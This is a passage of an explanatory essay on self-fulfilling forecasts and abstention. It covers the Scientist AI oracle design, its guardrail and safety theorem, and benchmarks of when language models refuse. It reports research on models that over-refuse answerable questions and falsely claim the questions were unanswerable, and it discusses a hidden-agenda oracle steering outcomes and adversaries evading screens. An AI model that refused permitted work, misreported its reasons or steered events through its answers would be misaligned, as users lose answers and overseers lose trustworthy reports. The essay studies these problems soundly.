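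Whether an interval is useful depends on the decision. If the candidate's party will stop funding the campaign when the chance is below 0.4, it can decide from "between 0.5 and 0.6" but not from "between 0.2 and 0.7". A reader of the wider interval also can't tell whether the oracle lacks polling data or the chance depends on the forecast. More polls would help only in the first case.

In the worst case, the answer is no more informative than a refusal. Suppose someone controls the chance of an event, perhaps by setting a wheel of fortune, and always sets it to a number outside the set that the oracle announces. Any strongly self-consistent set must contain the chance that results from announcing it, so the only such set is the set of all numbers from 0 to 1. The oracle can truthfully report that the chance is between 0 and 1, which the questioner already knew.

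The smallest set can also leave out possibilities that matter. In Heitzig's version of the founder's question, her chance of success is 0.4 if the system refuses to answer, and ambiguity in an answer moves her chance back towards 0.4. The smallest set covers roughly 0.1 to 0.26, with scattered points up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated forecasts that start at 0.4 fall towards 0.1. The founder would never learn that a confident forecast could have made her likely to succeed.

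A second version of the method requires the set to include every number that would be correct if announced. In this example, it reports everything from 0.1 to 0.9. After hearing this, the founder has a chance of about 0.41, close to what it would have been after a refusal. The designer has to choose between the two versions, but can do so before anyone asks a question, so the oracle has no choice to exploit. Heitzig suggests this as a way for the Scientist AI design to handle several self-consistent estimates.

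Both versions assume that the oracle already knows *f*(*C*) for every set it might announce. With whole percentages, that means knowing the reactions to 101 forecasts if it announces single numbers, 5,151 if it announces intervals, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ if it can announce any set. Heitzig's theorem about intervals requires only the reactions to single numbers and to a refusal. But the oracle first has to know that the theorem's conditions hold, and the founder's reaction to ambiguity violates them.

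Rice's theorem limits what a screen can determine from a program for *f*, but a forecaster usually has no such program, because nobody knows how voters would have reacted to forecasts that were never published.

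## Scientist AI, which builds statements about its own answers in levels

The Scientist AI design uses a predictor to estimate how people would react to unpublished forecasts. A surrounding program then searches for an answer that will still be correct after people have read it, so the design doesn't refuse a question merely because it is self-referential. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the formal version, which LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, released in July 2026. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the aim is an AI that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals of its own.

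### The predictor and the scaffold

The predictor estimates the probability of a statement *y* given a condition *x*. For example, *x* might be "It rains on election day" and *y* might be "The candidate wins". Training pushes these estimates towards the Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, one gives every possible causal explanation of the world a starting weight, then multiplies each weight by how probable that explanation makes a fixed set of records. Shorter explanations start with more weight. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the group's earlier proposal, ten extra bits of length divide the starting weight by 1,024.

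Some records state measured or proved facts, while the others state only that a source made a claim. For example, "This society's website claims that the Earth is flat" is a true record, and the predictor has to work out separately whether the claim is true.

Once the starting weights and the records are fixed, each query has a single correct estimate, unless its condition has probability zero. Training rewards the predictor for matching that estimate, regardless of what happens after an answer is released, so the predictor gains nothing in training by steering its readers.

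The program surrounding the predictor, called the "scaffold", releases either a probability written with a fixed number of binary digits or the symbol "noprediction". The predictor and the scaffold together form the question-answering system.

### Earlier advice on which questions to ask

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) tries to avoid self-reference by choosing questions carefully. It requires each query to have exactly one valid probability, because a hidden agent could influence events by choosing among several. It recommends leaving the AI out of the question. Where that is impossible, the question should stipulate that the answer has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it immediately, as with the counterfactual oracle. A guardrail rejects queries with impossible conditions, for which the conditional probability is zero divided by zero.

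These precautions miss self-referential questions such as a founder's "Will this start-up succeed?", which doesn't mention the AI or contain an impossible condition. Adding the condition that nobody reads the answer would turn it into a different question.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, recommends asking another kind of counterfactual question during training, namely how likely an event would be if the system were to output *q*, for different values of *q*. In this counterfactual people do read the answer, so the replies describe the reaction function. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring these replies are accurate is an open problem. The formal paper turns the advice into a requirement on the predictor and adds rules for choosing which *q* to release.

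For public use, the overview does suggest a screen that would allow only factual questions and none about the behaviour of agents. This is meant to prevent misuse, such as asking what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Read strictly, the rule would also exclude questions about elections and markets, where most self-fulfilling forecasts occur. But it would still allow a question about a machine that reads the answer and does the opposite.

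### How the levels work

Every query has a released answer, and people may want to ask about that answer. Each such question is another query with its own released answer, so defining the list of all possible statements seems to require already having the list. Bengio and colleagues avoid this circularity by building the statements in levels. The steps below simplify their numbering slightly.

1. Level 0 contains ordinary statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each of which is definitely true or false.
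2. Combine these statements using "and" and "not". Any two combinations form a query, one as the condition and the other as the statement to assess.
3. For each query and each binary digit of its released answer, add the statement that this digit is 1. These statements make up level 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps to obtain level 2, and so on without end.

Suppose that answers have three binary digits, so that 0.101 stands for 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8.

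| Level | A statement at this level | The query about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "The candidate wins" | A: How likely is the candidate to win? |
| 1 | "The first digit of the answer released to A is 1" | B: How likely is the system to answer A with 1/2 or more? |
| 2 | "The first digit of the answer released to B is 1" | C: How likely is the system to answer B with 1/2 or more? |

If the system answers B with 7/8, the level-2 statement is true, regardless of the answer it later gives about the candidate. Combining digits gives more precise statements. For example, "The first digit is 1, the second is not, and the third is 1" means the released answer to A is exactly 5/8.

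A statement about a released answer contains the full text of the query, which must already exist at an earlier level. The statement therefore can't name its own query, just as no text can contain a complete quotation of itself. Two queries can't name each other, because each would have to come before the other. Yablo's endless list can't be built either, because the levels would have to go down forever.

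### Self-reference at level 0

Bengio and colleagues introduce the levels to make their definition work and don't claim that the levels exclude self-referential questions. The cases below are inferences from the paper's definitions, and the paper doesn't discuss them.

The statement "At noon on 1 June, the system will publish a number below one half" has a definite truth value and names no query, so it belongs to level 0. If someone submits it as the question the system is due to answer at noon on 1 June, publishing any number below one half makes the statement true, and publishing any other number makes it false, so no number is correct.

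Level 1 contains a formal statement of the same fact, that the system releases a number whose first digit is 0. Under the definitions, the two wordings are separate variables, and the predictor has to learn that they always agree. Bengio and colleagues give a similar example of separate variables, a mass in kilograms and the same mass in pounds.

Deleting every description of the system from level 0 would still leave statements such as "The program prints a star by midnight" and "The candidate wins", which don't mention the system but may depend on what it publishes.

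The levels restrict what a statement can name, but a higher-level fact can still affect a lower-level one. For example, the number released in reply to query A is a level-1 fact, and it can change who wins the election, which is a level-0 fact. The paper rules out only influences on the records already used in training and, in practice, causes that come later than their effects. Tarski could keep truth out of his lowest language because no formula of that language defines it, but publishing a number is an event that ordinary words can describe.

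The levels don't cover the ideal estimate either. Let P(*y*) be the posterior probability of *y*. Bengio and colleagues treat "P(*y*) is less than *b*" as a mathematical claim that the ideal predictor gets right, except when P(*y*) equals *b* exactly. If level 0 contains arithmetic and can define P, the diagonal lemma gives a statement *G* equivalent to "P(*G*) is less than 0.9". If P(*G*) were below 0.9, *G* would be true and the ideal predictor would have to give it a probability of 1. If P(*G*) were above 0.9, *G* would be false and would have to get 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(*G*) must be exactly 0.9, which makes *G* false. The exception therefore arises for a statement that anyone can construct, and the ideal predictor gives that false statement a probability of 90%.

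### Released answers as interventions

To estimate a reaction function, the predictor has to distinguish observing an answer from causing it. Suppose a forecaster publishes 90% when private polls favour the candidate, which happens half the time, and 10% when they don't. Voters ignore the forecast, and the candidate wins 80% of the time after good polls and 40% after bad ones. Someone who sees a forecast of 90% can infer good polls and an 80% chance of winning. But if a fault made the forecaster publish 90% regardless of the polls, the chance would be 60%, the average of 80% and 40%.

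The second number describes an intervention, which causal modellers write as "do". The design requires the predictor to answer queries of the form

Q(*y* | *x*, do(released answer = *q*)),

which means the estimated probability of *y*, given *x*, if something sets the released answer to *q*. Such an intervention may change estimates about the future but not about the past.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that designers stage small situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and add the results to the training records. They also assume that every future event works by the same causal mechanism as some past event. This assumption is reasonable if voters react to an AI's forecast as they do to an opinion poll, but more doubtful for the first AI forecaster that a whole electorate trusts.

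*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on GreaterWrong about the earlier proposal, argues that no amount of passive data can establish what causes what, so an AI would have to act on the world or start with causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The staged situations partly answer the objection because they are experiments that people run for the AI. But these are small tests, and people may react differently in an election.

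Another objection in the essay is that an AI probably couldn't predict the world without modelling itself. It has less force against the 2026 version, which explicitly models its own released answers.

The formal language also has a gap. Expressions with "do" don't belong to any level, so the language can describe a released answer but not the queries the scaffold uses to choose it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fixing it to later work.

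### Choosing which answer to release

The scaffold looks for a number *q* that satisfies the consistency constraint:

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(released answer = *q*)).

This is the fixed-point condition *f*(*q*) = *q*, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction function. The table applies it to four questions in whole percentages, assuming the predictor's estimates are right.

| Question | Answers that satisfy the constraint | Released answer | Resulting chance |
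|---|---|---|---|
| Election, gradual reaction | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The founder's start-up | 10%, 80%, 90% | Depends on the criterion | Same as the answer |
| Election, reaction that jumps at 50% | None | 49% | 70% |
| "Will you publish a number below one half?" | None | 50% | 0% |

When several answers satisfy the constraint, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people have audited. One permitted criterion is to choose the answer with the lowest predicted risk of a specified harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the number closest to 50%, the founder hears 80% and will probably succeed. If her product could cause the specified harm, the first criterion might select 10%, and she will probably fail. An audit lets people see which criterion affected her chances, but it doesn't make that criterion neutral.

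Rounding can also create extra solutions. With eight binary digits, the gradual election has two solutions, 153/256 and 154/256, because the exact answer of 0.6 lies between them. They are so close that the choice between them hardly matters.

When no answer satisfies the constraint, the scaffold may release the one with the smallest mismatch. In the election where the reaction jumps, an answer of 49% leads to a 70% chance, a mismatch of 21 points, while an answer of 50% leads to a 20% chance, a mismatch of 30 points. The scaffold would then release 49%, which is still wrong, and someone who sees only that number can't tell that the system found no correct answer.

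The paper also permits the scaffold to use the size of the mismatch to decide whether to release an answer. A designer could have it output "noprediction" whenever the smallest mismatch exceeds, say, five points. This rule would screen for paradox without relying on a question's wording. It needs only 99 estimates if answers run from 1% to 99%, so it finishes if the predictor does.

Such a screen depends on the accuracy of the predictor's estimates. The paper's accuracy claims assume growing amounts of data and computing power, and they apply to the queries people typically submit. Bengio and colleagues note that the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries, and they exclude deliberately deceptive queries from their analysis. Someone trying to trick the system would choose these kinds of queries.

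Copies of the system cause another difficulty, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose a program runs its own copy of the system and prints a star if the copy answers below 50%, and the system is asked whether a star will appear. Setting the released answer to *q* might or might not count as setting the copy's answer too. If it does, the scaffold finds that no number satisfies the constraint. If it doesn't, the predictor gives the same estimate whatever *q* is, say 30%, and 30% satisfies the constraint. The copy then also answers 30%, so the star appears. The designer therefore has to specify that the intervention covers copies, and the predictor has to recognise them.

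### "noprediction" and the guardrail

The predictor always produces a number, and only the scaffold can output "noprediction". Each released answer has an extra digit, digit zero, that records whether the system withheld its prediction. The levels include a statement for every digit, so the language includes statements about abstention, unlike Datalog, whose rules can't refer to the value "undefined".

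Questions about abstention can therefore cause the same problems as they do in English. The best answer to "Will you abstain on this question?" is the smallest number the system can release, since it never releases exactly 0 or 1. The question "Will you abstain or publish a number below one half?" has no correct answer. Under the smallest-mismatch rule, the system releases 50%, which is wrong. With the five-point cut-off, it would abstain and assert nothing false.

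The paper itself uses "noprediction" to prevent harm. Designers specify a harmful event *H*, and the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of *H* if the system releases its answer and if it abstains. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of *H* by at least a set threshold compared with abstaining, the system abstains.

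Suppose *H* has a 1% chance if the system abstains and a 3% chance if it answers. Answering roughly triples the odds, which raises the log-odds by about 1.12. With a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to roughly doubling the odds, the system abstains. If answering raised the chance only to 1.5%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.41, and the system would answer.

### When abstaining has consequences

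The guardrail treats abstention as an output that has its own effects, which works well when silence is dangerous. Suppose a town asks how likely its river is to flood, and *H* is the event that people drown. If residents take silence to mean they are safe, abstaining might carry a 6% risk of *H* and an honest forecast only 2%. Answering then adds no risk compared with abstaining, so the system answers.

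Now suppose that residents take silence as a warning and leave, so that abstaining carries a 2% risk. An honest forecast of a 10% chance of flooding would persuade them to stay and carries a 6% risk. Answering would raise the log-odds by about 1.14, so the guardrail withholds a correct forecast. The harm from an unnecessary evacuation counts only if the designers included it in *H*. Residents who understand the rule can also infer from the silence that an answer would have increased the danger.

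Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They assume in their framework that abstaining is the cautious option and that people do nothing in response. They say the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risks. When the guardrail controls an AI that acts, they recommend giving that AI a safe default action.

### What the safety theorem proves

The main theorem is about harm and doesn't show that released answers are correct. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set amount, compared with always abstaining. By this definition, a system that always abstains is safe.

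Training starts from a random predictor. Group the possible predictors by how far their estimates are from the Bayesian posterior, and let *R* be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group at the start. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a group. The theorem states that training produces a dangerous predictor with probability at most

*C* × *R*.

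If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

The paper assumes that such a *C* exists, and the bound then follows easily. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small because a dangerous predictor must underestimate harm on many queries in a coordinated way, and nothing in training rewards such coordination. They illustrate this with a chatbot that could do serious harm only if the guardrail made 10,000 separate mistakes. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Real mistakes may not be independent, and the theorem doesn't assume they are. In practice nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. A search could refute a small *R* by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

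The theorem doesn't cover the choice of a self-consistent answer either. The release policy in its definitions uses the predictor's plain estimate, Q(*y* | *x*), without an intervention. Suppose the predictor in the gradual election, where a forecast of *p* produces a chance of 0.3 + 0.5*p*, thinks the system is equally likely to release 0.2 or 0.8. Its plain estimate is then 0.55, but releasing that number produces a chance of 0.575. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact.

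## Language models that are allowed not to answer

In the Scientist AI design, a separate layer of code decides when to abstain. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT instead learn from examples and rewards when to write words like "I don't know". Researchers can measure how often a model wrongly answers or wrongly abstains on a particular set of questions. Better training can lower these error rates, but no training can overcome the limit on coverage that Imamura proved for arithmetic.

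### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer definitively. These are of six kinds: questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion, have an unclear purpose, or leave out a necessary fact. An example of the last kind is a question that asks for a dog's dose at "5mg/kg" without giving the dog's weight.

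Self-referential questions are not one of the six kinds, and they would be awkward to add. The benchmark labels each question in advance as answerable or not, and usually stores a correct answer for the answerable ones. The correct answer to "Will you answer no to this question?" depends on the model's reply, so the marking program would have to read the reply before determining the correct answer.

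The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Responses that gave a partial answer or expressed uncertainty also counted as abstentions, so the standard is looser than an explicit "no answer".

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers and almost never on one medical set. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as with 405 billion.

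### Reasoning past the point of refusal

Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models usually do best. When a question left out a necessary fact, the models often invented it and solved the resulting problem. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

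A likely cause is that this training rewards correct final answers but not abstaining, so a model can only gain by guessing. Instructions listing when to abstain improved the results, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that they fix the underlying problem.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked a necessary condition or were otherwise faulty, and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so on 17% to 54% of the faulty problems. In the remaining cases, a model either made up what was missing or kept reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

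Many of these models had the information they needed to abstain. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the endless reasoning at the word "wait" and demanded an answer, the models correctly answered "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the cases. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could also distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

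Liu and colleagues then used this internal signal to decide when to encourage the model to abstain. This works like a screen that runs during the reasoning instead of before it. Abstention on the faulty problems rose to between 61% and 78%. Accuracy on solvable problems changed only slightly, by between +0.7 and −2.5 percentage points.

### Abstaining because the option is there

The opposite mistake is over-refusal, abstaining on questions the system could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that offering the option to abstain can alone cause over-refusal. They used 1,000 logic problems, each with premises that determine whether a conclusion is true or false. The main tests, in a revised version of the paper, used three small models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite).

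When the models could answer only "True" or "False", they got between 62% and 88% right, depending on the model and the set of problems. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Adding the same option to ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The models chose the third option almost as often when it was an unrelated word, "Cerulean" or "Triangular", and one response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

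Ling and colleagues then took the problems on which the models had abstained, removed the third option and asked again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would get 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share *α* of these problems and guesses the rest, then

*α* + (1 − *α*)/2 = 0.66,

so *α* is about 32%. On this reading, a third of the abstentions withheld an answer that the model had, and two-thirds were reasonable. But the same 66% would result if the model had a two-in-three chance on every problem, so the figure can't show how many answers it really knew. The results also varied widely. GPT-5.4-nano scored 52.5% on the harder set, which is no better than guessing, while the best result for any model and set was 83.4%.

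The models' explanations were much less reliable than their abstentions. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they could not solve the problem or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set. All of these problems had a definite answer, so that explanation was false even when the model could only have guessed.

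The test offered only two explanations, and a model might have given a better one in its own words. Still, a designer shouldn't treat a model's explanation of its refusal as a record of the cause. If a model says that a question is paradoxical, someone has to check whether both answers would be wrong. A reason recorded by the code that stopped the system, such as an expired time limit, is more trustworthy.

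The abstentions did carry some information. On another 600 problems whose premises leave the conclusion open, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. In the Gemma family, training to follow instructions increased over-refusal in the small versions, but most of that increase disappeared in the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The strongest current systems may therefore do better than the three small models.

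### Putting a price on wrong answers

Whether a model with a two-in-three chance of being right should answer depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, score a correct answer as +1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −*λ*. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 10, it should answer only if it is more than 91% sure.

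A paradoxical question has *p* = 0, so any penalty for a wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice. With no penalty, a wrong answer and an abstention score the same, so training does not favor abstaining.

Telling models about the penalty for a wrong answer had little effect on how often they abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three sets of questions with stated penalties of up to 100. On 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty. The clearest effect was on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o abstained on 5% with no stated penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100.

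In one case, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for two people's combined salary after a rise. It wrote that the question was ambiguous and that abstaining was safest, but then answered 99,076.92. The benchmark marked this wrong, although it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%, so error rates like these depend on the answer key as well as on the model.

Mohamadi and colleagues got much larger effects by using the penalty in training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. For each penalty, they trained a separate copy of a small model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They later repeated the experiment with a larger model on hard competition math problems.

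| Penalty | Confidence needed to answer | Puzzles answered | Puzzles wrong | Maths answered | Maths wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nearly all | 16% | 99.9% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 80.5% | 3% | 93.9% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 70–85% | About 2% | 91.8% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 66.5% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | About 60% | Under 1% | 65.6% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 95% | None | None | Not tested | Not tested |

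The wrong-answer rates are percentages of all questions, including those on which the model abstained. The puzzle figures for penalties of 0 and 5 follow from the average scores that Mohamadi and colleagues report.

In mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 prevented about six wrong answers for every correct answer lost, but raising it from 5 to 10 lost nearly eight correct answers for every wrong one prevented. At a penalty of 10, the model usually abstained on 878 of the 2,538 problems. The model trained without a penalty got 75% of those 878 right. At a penalty of 20, the puzzle model abstained on every problem.

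A model that knows less starts abstaining on almost every question at a lower penalty. On medical questions, a small model with a penalty of 5 answered only 7% and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% because it was rarely 91% sure of an answer.

Alternatively, one model can be trained to state its confidence, and only answers with high enough stated confidence are released. This tests how well a model can predict whether its own answer is correct. In mathematics, at a penalty of 10, the model trained this way was wrong on 2.6% of problems, about the same as the model trained to abstain, but it answered only 45% of them, compared with 66% for the abstaining model. Its stated confidence was informative but too inaccurate for such a strict cut-off.

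### Asking again

The models generate their words partly at random, so a model that abstains once may answer the next time. Mohamadi and colleagues used this to recover answers lost to abstention. With the penalty set to 1, they gave the model each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at the first definite answer. The share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and the share of wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%.

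That is a good trade for puzzles, but a paradoxical question has no correct answer to recover. If a model abstains on such a question nine times out of ten, independently each time, someone who asks it up to ten times has a 65% chance of getting a wrong answer. Real abstentions are more stable. In Ling and colleagues' test, the models abstained again on all three repeats for 66% of the problems they had declined, compared with about 8% if the choices had been independent. A designer who needs a firm refusal still has to store it, as with refusals meant to hide information.

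### Whether different refusals share a mechanism

None of these experiments measured abstention on paradoxical questions. Their results would be a better guide to such questions if a model used one internal mechanism for every kind of refusal. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared refusals of ambiguous questions, questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and harmful requests.

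They wrote pairs of questions that differed in one or two phrases. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, and adding "2006" makes it clear. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions gives a direction for that kind of refusal. Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

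In the main model, which has 4 billion parameters, the three similarities were between 0.09 and 0.19. Each direction is a list of 2,560 numbers, and two random lists of that length would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative, so the overlap is real but small. Changing the model's activity along one direction also changed how often it abstained for other reasons, though not equally in every case. The evidence comes from two small models and doesn't cover self-reference, but it suggests that a model trained to admit missing knowledge won't necessarily abstain on a paradox, so a designer should test the two separately.

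### What a screen costs when paradoxes are rare

Even a fairly accurate screen can refuse far more good questions than paradoxical ones if nearly all questions are good. Suppose a system receives 100,000 questions, 100 of them paradoxical. If we borrow the refusal rates from Ling and colleagues' logic problems for illustration, the screen refuses 85.1% of the paradoxical questions and 34.5% of the others. That is about 85 paradoxical questions and 34,500 good ones, or about 405 good questions for each paradoxical one.

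In general, if a share *s* of the questions is paradoxical, and the screen refuses a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the number of good questions lost per bad one stopped is

(1 − *s*)*f* / (*sh*).

| Screen | 1 in 100 paradoxical | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 85.1%, wrongly refuses 34.5% | 40 | 405 | 4,054 |
| Stops 95%, wrongly refuses 1% | 1.0 | 10.5 | 105 |
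| Stops 95%, wrongly refuses 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.5 |

Under Mohamadi and colleagues' scoring rule, a screen loses 1 point for each good question it blocks, assuming the system would have answered correctly, and avoids a penalty of *λ* points for each paradoxical question it blocks. A screen that blocks 10.5 good questions for every paradoxical one is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than 10.5 times as bad as a correct answer is good. That may be true for a system that controls a power station, but probably not for one that helps with homework.

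A screen that detects self-reference perfectly can still refuse many answerable questions, because not every self-referential question is paradoxical. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 questions are self-referential, and that 900 of those have at least one correct answer, like the forecast of 0.6 for the election. The screen refuses all 1,000, so it blocks nine answerable questions for each paradoxical one.

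These figures also assume that the share of paradoxical questions and the error rates stay fixed. Someone trying to trick the system can raise that share by sending many paradoxical questions, which makes a screen more worthwhile. But they will soon learn which questions the screen misses and send only those.
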